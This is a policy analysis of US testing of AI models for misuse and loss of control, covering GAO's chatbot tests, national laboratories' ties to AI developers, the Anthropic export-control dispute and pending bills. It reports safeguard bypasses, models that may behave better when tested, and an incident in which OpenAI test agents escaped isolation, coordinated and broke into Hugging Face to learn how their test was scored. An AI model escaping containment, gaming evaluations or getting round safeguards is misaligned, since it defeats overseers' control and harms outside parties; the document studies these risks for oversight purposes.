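GAO's results are weak evidence of how much the chatbots added. Anthropic objected that there was no comparison with people using ordinary sources, so the test didn't measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It nevertheless wrote in its public summary that the chatbots produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That may be true, but GAO had no second group of investigators working without a chatbot for comparison. It also wrote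 in the summary that the information itself wasn't new.

Readers can't use these tests to rank the platforms. Each platform faced only one scenario, and MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance. The tests are better evidence that safeguards can fail, because one failure is enough to show that. All the versions tested were on public sale, so the results don't show what an unreleased model could do, or what any of these models could do without safeguards.

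### What GAO held back

GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques for bypassing safeguards, the instructions for the attacks and the name of the platform behind each result. Even so, Walsh described a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the report. He thought staying silent would have meant ignoring the problem.

These omissions made the results harder to check. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. An agency can meet such a request by giving the company the prompts in confidence.

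Readers also can't settle the arguments between GAO and the companies. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added from their own research. GAO responded by pointing to its explanation of its methods. The investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, so nobody else can judge how much came from the chatbot without the transcripts.

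OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses broke its policies, and it said Astra refused the prompts behind those. GAO did not verify this. Even if it had, the result would be only weak evidence of better safeguards, because the investigators had written the requests for an older model, and an attacker who is refused can change the wording.

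Despite these gaps, readers of GAO's report know far more about its investigation than about any recent CAISI evaluation. The report identifies the platforms tested and describes the investigators' access, roughly how long they took, the kind of harm they examined, their conclusions and where the companies disagreed.

### Does secrecy protect anything?

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A published transcript could teach attackers how to make a weapon or get round a safeguard. Published questions could end up in a model's training data, and a report could expose a developer's trade secrets. Each of these reasons justifies withholding certain details, but not everything.

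Published test results could help attackers mainly by including the prompts and the useful answers, which GAO left out. If the results reveal a flaw that the developer can fix, testers can also wait for the fix before publishing. In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report, and both organizations later described the problem publicly.

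An overall conclusion can also help an attacker, who could learn from it which chatbot gives unusually good advice on pathogens. But developers already publish conclusions of this kind. Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 giving significant help with weapons, and OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as Critical.

The argument for withholding results is stronger for open-weight models, since nobody can add safeguards to downloaded copies. Yet some of the most detailed findings CAISI has published are about these models, including DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate. If that was safe to publish, a general conclusion about a closed model with working safeguards should usually be safe too.

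Testers can publish the scores and keep the questions secret. Scale AI did this with its chemistry test, DualChem, because models can become too closely fitted to widely circulated tests, its policy head told FedScoop. Outsiders still can't judge whether the questions are good. CAISI could ask experts who didn't help write the questions to review them in confidence, then publish the experts' opinion.

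Classified hacking tests are harder for outsiders to check, since the NSA can't describe the attacks in its benchmark without showing adversaries the gaps. It could still say that a named model had passed the threshold, or that a review had taken place.

A government review may well uncover trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies taking part in the new process could face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. A short public notice wouldn't need to include any of that. The name of an unreleased model could be commercially sensitive, but only until the company announces it.

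The table applies these objections to six facts that would help readers judge a test.

| Fact | Main risk in releasing it | How to limit the risk | Who has released something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Reveals an unannounced product | Wait until the launch | UK AISI, in its network test |
| Access level | Very little | None needed | UK AISI, which said it had switched off safeguards |
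| Time spent | Gives attackers a rough idea of the effort needed | Give only the total | GAO, with its limit of 12 hours |
| Type of task | May show which attacks the testers overlooked | Name only the field and the general kind of test | Anthropic, for biology in the Claude 4 card |
| Overall conclusion | May point attackers to a dangerous model | Publish after the developer improves its safeguards | OpenAI, on Astra's hacking ability |
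| Disagreement with the developer | May involve sensitive details | Give the subject of the dispute without the evidence | GAO, which printed the companies' replies |

Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are the main case where even a general conclusion may be unsafe to publish, because it could confirm that the model had produced a real secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could probably still disclose the model version, the test dates and the testers' level of access to the model.

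Another argument for secrecy is that American testing is voluntary, so companies might stop offering their models if bad results became public. This may be the best argument in practice, since a policy of publishing results achieves nothing if companies don't submit models. But after both institutes published their 2024 tests, Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with them, and UK AISI has continued to receive models while publishing critical findings. The companies may have accepted publication because the results did them little harm. They might be much less willing to cooperate if a finding forced one of them to delay a profitable model.

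Publishing the six facts would let readers spot an obviously weak test, such as one that lasted two days and used a fully safeguarded version of a model that the developer later changed. But only someone with access to the secret records could repeat the test or confirm that the testers had marked the answers correctly. GAO is an obvious candidate because it already audits NNSA, has staff with security clearances, and has a legal right to see most agency records. It could examine a sample of CAISI's and NNSA's evaluations and tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusions, while leaving out the prompts and answers, as it did with the chatbots.

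## Can a laboratory judge a company whose products it uses?

When outsiders can't check a test, they have to rely on the independence of the people who ran it. The national laboratories help test commercial AI models for danger, and thousands of their scientists use the same companies' models for research. A laboratory that reports a problem with a model may therefore be criticising one of its own suppliers.

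### What the laboratories get from AI companies

Los Alamos has an especially close relationship with OpenAI. The two announced their biology study in July 2024. Six months later, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), they agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer, for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI planned to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models.

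OpenAI went beyond an ordinary subscription by giving Los Alamos a copy of a model's trained parameters. A company representative, accompanied by armed security, brought them to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network the same year. In late August, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running there for national security research. NNSA's planned uses for the computer included studying how plutonium ages. When Los Alamos published its biology paper that December, it had been using OpenAI's models on a classified computer for more than three months.

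Scientists elsewhere tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems at the "AI Jam" on 28 February 2025, a one-day event that OpenAI and nine DOE laboratories hosted. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports about 1,500 participants and more than 20,000 prompts, or roughly 13 each.

The Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to apply AI to research at the laboratories, brought in many more companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists those that had signed memoranda of understanding by December of that year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI, are all on the list. Many of the others sell chips or computing.

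DOE announced no payments with those agreements, but large contributions followed. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported that members of the Genesis consortium, which includes all 17 laboratories, had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion includes the earlier commitments.

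Nvidia ($1 billion) and AMD ($500 million), which mainly design chips, account for more than 60% of the $2.4 billion. OpenAI's $200 million is about 8% of the total, but it is still more than the $150 million Congress allocated to DOE for building AI models with industry. The $150 million figure comes from *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A computing credit probably costs a company less than its face value, so the comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's contribution.

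The table also includes reporting on the models in use from Axios (*These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026), FedScoop (*Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*) and Jamison (*Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*, 2026).

| Developer | Use of its models at the laboratories | Contribution to Genesis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning models on Venado; open-weight models at Argonne | $200 million |
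| Anthropic | Claude at Livermore and Berkeley, and in a pilot at Idaho (as of February 2026) | Yes, amount not reported |
| Google | Open-weight Gemma models at Argonne | Yes, amount not reported |
| Microsoft | Worked with OpenAI to put models on Venado | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear |

### Would a laboratory soften its findings?

A laboratory may soften its findings about a company because it depends on the company's goodwill for access to closed models and benefits from the company's products. It could do this without anyone lying. A tester could give up after the easy attacks failed, or write "inconclusive" where a less friendly tester would have written "worrying".

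A developer that disliked a laboratory's findings could refuse to supply its next model. However, CAISI negotiates access for the laboratories in its taskforce, so a company would find it hard to punish one of them without offending the rest of the government. The laboratories don't need a developer's goodwill to test open-weight models, and Argonne already runs several on its own computers. CSIS also points out that the laboratories hold decades of scientific data and can produce more through simulations, while AI companies are running short of good training data. A developer would have to weigh losing the chance to use that data against the embarrassment of a bad report.

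The premise that the laboratories benefit from the company's products is easier to support. Los Alamos said in 2025 that scientists across the laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. One staff member told Vox that demand for the model on Venado was overwhelming from the start, and added, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

The three weapons laboratories have nevertheless begun building an alternative. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that they trained together without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained the model on its own files and sent the others only the updated parameters, which software averaged into a single model. The project's leader at Sandia, Siva Rajamanickam, said that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions about NNSA's work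 because they haven't seen its specialised data. With only a prototype, the laboratories still depend on their suppliers, but Rajamanickam was evidently willing to criticise the suppliers' products in public.

The laboratories' publications on these models show no sign of softened findings. The Los Alamos biology paper criticised OpenAI's multimodal system for giving volunteers wrong instructions. Los Alamos's earlier summary overstated the study's result, but the overstatement makes the models look more dangerous as well as more useful. In Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam*, Brookhaven National Laboratory's article about the AI Jam, a scientist says that ChatGPT writes small programs well but "sometimes makes mistakes".

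These criticisms are mild, though, and do OpenAI little harm. A finding that one of its models could help design a nuclear weapon would harm it far more, and NNSA would keep that finding secret. So the evidence of candour comes from criticisms that were easy to make.

Laboratory staff's attitudes could also affect what they look for. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that he had no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and didn't think he had ever discussed the subject with colleagues. People can hold that view without any influence from OpenAI, but a tester who thinks loss of control isn't worth discussing may not search very hard for early signs of it. This matters less because CAISI leads the testing for that risk.

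### Do users make better testers?

Using a model every day also teaches people how to get good answers from it. A weapons scientist who has spent months with a model on Venado will know which phrasings work, when to include an example and which confident answers to doubt. Testers need these skills to get a model's best performance, and a scientist who first uses the model during a two-week evaluation may not learn them in time.

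Scientists at the AI Jam were mostly finding out whether the two companies' models could help with their research, although the organisers presented the event partly as testing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described it as a systematic evaluation of the models, and Anthropic said it built on the company's security testing with NNSA. Anthropic expected to use the scientists' feedback to improve Claude. Such feedback is useful to a supplier and its customers, but it doesn't show whether a model would help someone cause mass harm.

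OpenAI also advises the laboratories. When it announced the Venado agreement, it said that its researchers with security clearances would review how scientists planned to use the models and consult on AI safety. These researchers probably know the models' weaknesses better than anyone at Los Alamos. But if Los Alamos then tested those models for danger, it might rely on the company's own idea of what is safe. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having its experienced users write the test questions and having staff who don't work with the company grade the answers.

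### Who pays the laboratories?

The government provides most of the laboratories' money, including what Los Alamos spent on the biology study, so a laboratory could displease a company and still keep its budget. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts federal commitments at about twice what the 11 companies pledged in October, though some of that money will go to researchers outside the laboratories.

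Some government money now depends on having a company as a partner. Wilkinson reports that in a $293 million funding round, DOE required applicants for large-team grants to bring in a private partner and encouraged small teams to do the same. Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 team awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories. A laboratory scientist who wants a large grant therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with industry, though the partner doesn't have to be a developer of frontier models.

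### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

The contractors that run the laboratories must follow federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest. A contractor has such a conflict when its other activities or relationships could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair competitive advantage. For example, a contractor that owned part of an AI developer would have a financial reason to judge that developer's model favourably.

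Federal contracting officers look for conflicts of interest and try to avoid or reduce them. They could give the evaluation to another laboratory or keep the people with the conflict away from it. An agency can also waive the rules when it decides that doing so serves the government. The laboratories have a stricter duty than the officers, since they must stay free of such conflicts.

DOE's conduct rules for laboratory contractors have also long barred individual employees from evaluating the technical work of an organisation that employs them or in which they hold a significant financial interest. A physicist with a large stake in OpenAI should therefore not grade GPT-6 Astra's answers about weapons.

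These rules deal mainly with outside business interests, and being an ordinary customer isn't one. A laboratory that runs Windows on its computers can still report a flaw in Windows. Free computing credits are a harder case because they help a laboratory's scientists do more research, which is good for its reputation. But they don't directly increase the contractor's profit. If a developer paid the contractor a fee to test its model, the conflict would be much clearer.

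The rules also depend on DOE's judgement, because the laboratories disclose their affairs to DOE rather than to the public. DOE leads the laboratories' work on Genesis and sought the companies' contributions. If those contributions compromised a laboratory's independence, DOE would have to find fault with its own programme.

### The government's interests

The administration wants American AI companies to succeed. At the AI Jam, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI to the Manhattan Project and called its development "a race that the United States must win". The military is also a customer, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes agreements that opened classified military systems to eight companies. Officials who want these companies to succeed and depend on their products could be tempted to play down a test result showing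 that a model is dangerous.

They could also be tempted to exaggerate the danger of a company they are fighting with. Anthropic became such a company after it refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 5 March 2026, about a week after Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's argument that a vendor can't "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

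The government created this label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on a system. Former officials, including a former CIA director, told lawmakers that using it against an American company for keeping its safeguards set a dangerous precedent. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called that use of the label "massive overreach". According to TechSpot, several companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon had said the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the same uses Anthropic had refused to allow. The dispute may therefore have been more about who set the limits than what they were.

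MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August against the wider restrictions on Anthropic's technology. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two sides also disagreed over whether a model was safe. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred even its own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led it to shut off both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes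 the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a bypass.

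Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It said no tester had found one for Fable 5, although the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow bypass, so a government that recalled models over such bypasses would stop almost all new releases.

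That argument is sound if Anthropic described the bypass correctly, but the company had a strong commercial reason to call it trivial, and the government didn't publish its evidence. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department was allowing both models back, less than three weeks after the order. Officials may have realised they had overreacted, or Anthropic may have fixed something.

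No public evidence links the restriction to the quarrel over military use. But the government imposed it on a company it was already fighting in court, without giving technical reasons that outsiders could assess, so it is hard to tell whether the restriction was a safety decision or a punishment. Developers may respond by telling the government less. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned in February that the action against Anthropic would discourage companies from speaking frankly with the government about how it should use their technology. A company that expects officials to use a bad test result against it in another dispute has the same reason to hold back.

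### Did the quarrel affect testing?

The Anthropic supply chain dispute interrupted at least some of the NSA's access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the loss on 23 June, three weeks after Trump gave the NSA a leading role in classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. It is unclear whether the staff who lost access were testing the model or using it for other work.

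The effect on NNSA is even less clear. DOE's review of its dealings with Anthropic, which followed Trump's February order, covered much more than testing. At Livermore alone, Claude was available across a laboratory of nearly 10,000 people.

The government didn't stop all testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, more than three months after the order, but it didn't name the agencies. The California ruling may since have removed the obstacle for DOE, because the decision the Pentagon won concerns the military's own systems and contracts. By October, Anthropic was contributing to the Genesis consortium. But if NNSA paused its nuclear tests for some of that time, nobody outside the government and the company would know which models it missed.

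### The security of shared systems

Closer ties between laboratories and AI companies also give attackers more ways in. Jacob Wentz, a research intern, explains in a CSIS article that the laboratories keep their nuclear weapons systems on closed networks but do much of their other work on less restricted ones. If companies and laboratories train models and share data on the less restricted networks, a spy who breaks into one partner's systems may reach another's information. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

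Wentz's more unusual worry is that the United States could mistake the theft of an AI model for spying on its nuclear arsenal. Suppose a foreign agency breaks into a shared system to steal a company's unreleased model. If American officials find the intruder near systems that support nuclear weapons work, they might retaliate far more severely than they would for the theft of trade secrets. Wentz adds that the same risk could deter some attackers, since they can't be sure how the United States would respond.

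He gives no example of such a mistake, and officials would probably investigate before retaliating. The danger also depends on how the partners build their systems. The copy of OpenAI's model on Venado is on a classified network, which is probably harder to break into than most places where a company keeps its models. A shared cloud is more exposed, and Wentz was especially concerned about the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing scientific data among government, universities and industry. He recommended that its operators check the identity of everyone who joins and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

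The same precaution would suit AI testing. A laboratory's records of an evaluation may include the questions that best expose dangerous knowledge, the methods that got past a model's safeguards and the answers that worked. An intruder who stole these records could use them to misuse the model, so a laboratory should keep them off any system it shares with the companies whose models it tests.

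## What do the tests leave out, and would a legal duty to test change that?

American testing of AI models has four large gaps. Developers can refuse to take part. The White House has reportedly excluded open-weight models from its newest tests. Testers pay more attention to misuse than to loss of human control. Tests before release come too late to prevent harm during development. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would close some of these gaps, but Congress had passed none by the start of December 2026.

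### Developers can decline

No US law requires a developer to hand over a closed model for testing. The largest developers have mostly cooperated so far. But a developer has the most reason to refuse when a test matters most, either because it suspects its new model is unusually dangerous or because a rival is about to release its own. It can also agree to a test but allow too little time, or supply a version that still has its safeguards.

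The informal system also burdens developers. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, an August 2026 Reuters report in the Business Times, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing. They complained that American models faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese ones appeared cheaper and more predictable to use. By then, officials had pushed Anthropic into withdrawing two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third.

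### Open-weight models

Two of Reuters' sources said the administration told developers on 4 August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models, which include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, through the voluntary tests. The rules are still secret, so outsiders can't check for exceptions.

CAISI can still download and test an open-weight model after its release, as it did with Kimi K3. But testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

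One argument for excluding open-weight models is that they trail the leading closed ones by several months, so the government will usually have tested a closed model of similar ability first and will know roughly what the open-weight model will be able to do. But the government would have no chance to ask for changes to the open-weight model itself, and that model's safeguards may be much weaker than the closed model's, as CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek's models.

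### Loss of control

Most American government tests measure how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm. Loss of control is a different risk, in which a model does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for and evades attempts to stop it. The Commerce Department agreed in 2024 to lead tests for this risk, but a year later it left autonomy off its list of examples of CAISI's work.

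Misuse and loss of control need different tests. To test for misuse, testers ask the model for something harmful and see whether they get it. To test for loss of control, they have to give the model an ordinary job and watch for behaviour that nobody requested. They can easily miss such behaviour if it is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks. Testers who run 100 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company that runs 100,000 a day would have about 100 incidents a day. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

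Testers have paid some attention to loss of control, as UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows. But no published presidential order directs a US agency to test for it, though one directs the NSA to test for hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

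METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to run in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

The harm came from OpenAI's own tests of what its agents could do, during which it learned by accident that it could not contain them. No user had to misuse a product. Because the harm happened during the developer's testing, a government review in the last 30 days before a release would not have prevented it. A law that requires more tests could make such accidents more common unless it also requires safer places to run them.

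### Three bills

Senators and representatives from both parties have proposed legal duties. The proposals most relevant to the laboratories are the ATOMIC Act, which covers only nuclear risk, and a broader bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The draft Great American AI Act would rely on private auditors and the Department of Commerce instead.

| | ATOMIC Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft |
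|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Nuclear | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, jobs and more | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Developers | Those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Mainly those with such a model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
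| Duty | Give DOE access and technical information | Join DOE's programme and hand over materials on request | Publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months |
| Penalty | None in the sponsors' summary | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on release | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Who gets the findings | Congress, within a year and then annually | Congress, within 360 days and then annually | CAISI receives the auditors' reports; developers publish risk assessments |
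| Duration | Seven years | Seven years | Three years |
| Status | Introduced in July 2026; with the House Science Committee | Introduced in September 2025; with the Senate Commerce Committee | Split into several bills; the safety part is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act on 27 July 2026. The bill would have NNSA create the evaluation programme (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026). The programme would use DOE's national laboratories (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

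The bill would restore much of the task that Biden gave NNSA by memorandum in 2024 and Trump withdrew in 2026. A president could not rescind it by signing another memorandum, because only Congress can repeal a law. The bill would also require developers to provide access, which Biden's memorandum did not.

The programme would look for what the sponsors call AI nuclear incidents. Deseret News (2026) reports that these include a model producing Restricted Data or giving help likely to serve someone trying to obtain a nuclear weapon unlawfully. They also include loss of control over nuclear weapons, materials or facilities, and "scheming" related to them. Published system cards leave open whether a model can produce Restricted Data. The programme's tests would settle that, though the public would probably not see the results.

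It is less clear what would happen after a bad result. Deseret News describes testing before public release, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention a power to delay a release. Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy, described the programme as research and said it was "not putting guardrails" on AI. The summary also doesn't mention a penalty for refusing access. The government might be able to ask a court to enforce the duty, but a stated fine would make refusal much less attractive.

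Caprio also defended the focus on the largest companies, arguing that many smaller developers train their models on answers from the larger companies' models, so testing those would effectively test the rest. That may be roughly true of what the models know, but DeepSeek's results show that it isn't true of their safeguards. A smaller developer could also train its model on material that the larger company never used.

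The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give DOE 90 days to set up a programme of classified testing. Developers would have to supply a model's code, parameters and training data if the Secretary of Energy asked for them. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in revenue could afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, but the fine could be higher and the release would be illegal.

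A developer would not have to pass any test. The ban applies only to companies that fail to take part or withhold material, so a company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model legally. The senators put off deciding what counts as too dangerous. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing AI that exceeds human abilities.

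The bill covers open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes open-source releases. DOE could enforce the bill against Meta or Nvidia but would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that posts its model online. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves out any developer that achieves similar ability with less computing. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

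The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot writing 120 words when asked for 100. DOE's testers would therefore have to decide which failures are worth measuring. The bill also does not mention the national laboratories. The Secretary could use them or build a team elsewhere in the department, though he would probably use them for nuclear questions.

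Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the **Great American AI Act** in June 2026. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times its current yearly budget.

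The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require audits by licensed private organisations, which would check whether a developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. CAISI would also evaluate models, but apparently using public or voluntarily provided information and the auditors' reports. A developer might therefore be able to refuse a government test, but not an audit. The Secretary of Energy would have a say in how the Commerce Department sets up CAISI, but the act would not assign the national laboratories a role.

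Auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. For nuclear weapons, a private auditor without access to Restricted Data couldn't do this without the government's help, and neither could the developer's own staff.

The draft was later split into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a yearly compliance audit of large developers. It reserves the deeper assessment by licensed verifiers for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

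The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering what happened at Hugging Face. Under the act, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring also counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But OpenAI took a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents, so a deadline that starts on discovery would not have produced an earlier warning.

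According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or internal use by emergency order, but only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The break-in shows why, since an attack on one company's computers might never have met the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

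### Checks without a new law

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard for hacking ability. In October 2026, it proposed a narrower change in which the Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards, while cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government divides the work similarly when it approves cloud services.

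The Federation argues that these centres would be independent because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. This is an advantage over the DOE laboratories, which accept AI companies' contributions through the Genesis Mission. But the centres already work for the defence agencies, including the NSA, so they would be less free to criticise a benchmark from their own sponsor's agency than to criticise a company.

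The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early. Both changes would improve the assessment of models that the government receives, but wouldn't make a reluctant developer submit one.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could examine how a company contains its agents during training, which a test just before release can't do. Auditors could also examine Meta and Nvidia, whose open-weight models the White House tests reportedly exclude.

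However, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may also check that a company follows its own procedures without ever testing a model. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor will have a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the client. Obernolte and Trahan addressed part of this problem in the FRONTIER Act by barring any financial interest between a developer and its compliance auditor, apart from payment for the work.

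### Which remedy closes which gap?

| Remedy | Developers can decline | Open-weight models | Loss of control | Harm during development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act | Closes it for nuclear risk and the largest developers, if enforceable | Partly: covers those developers, but with no clear power to delay a release | Only for nuclear weapons, materials and facilities | Little effect |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Closes it for models above the threshold | Covered, but hard to enforce abroad | Covered, with a very broad definition | Partly: duties can begin with training, but no rules on containing tests |
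| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Audits compulsory; government tests apparently still voluntary | Covered for large developers, through plans and audits | Covered in audits and incident reports | Partly: incident reports, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act |
| Federation's proposal | No effect | No effect | No effect; concerns hacking only | No effect |
| Accord's auditor | No effect; the accord is voluntary | Possible for companies that signed | Depends on what the auditor examines | Possible, if the auditor checks controls during training |

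As written, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would close the most gaps, but its effect would depend on what DOE did with the access. The ATOMIC Act covers far less, but it addresses nuclear risk, the one field where nobody outside the government can do the work. The two would complement each other, since a general law could require access while a nuclear programme supplied the experts.

None of the five clearly requires a developer to run dangerous tests in a secure place. For a case like Hugging Face, such a rule would probably help more than another evaluation. The weapons laboratories also already have secure computers.

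### Objections to compulsory testing

The most common worry is delay. The senators set no deadline for DOE to finish testing a model, so a slow department could hold up a release if it decided that full participation by the developer lasts until the tests are over. Congress could set a time limit, but models might then be released before testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model but the developer may release it if CAISI misses the deadline. It concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to complete evaluations on time.

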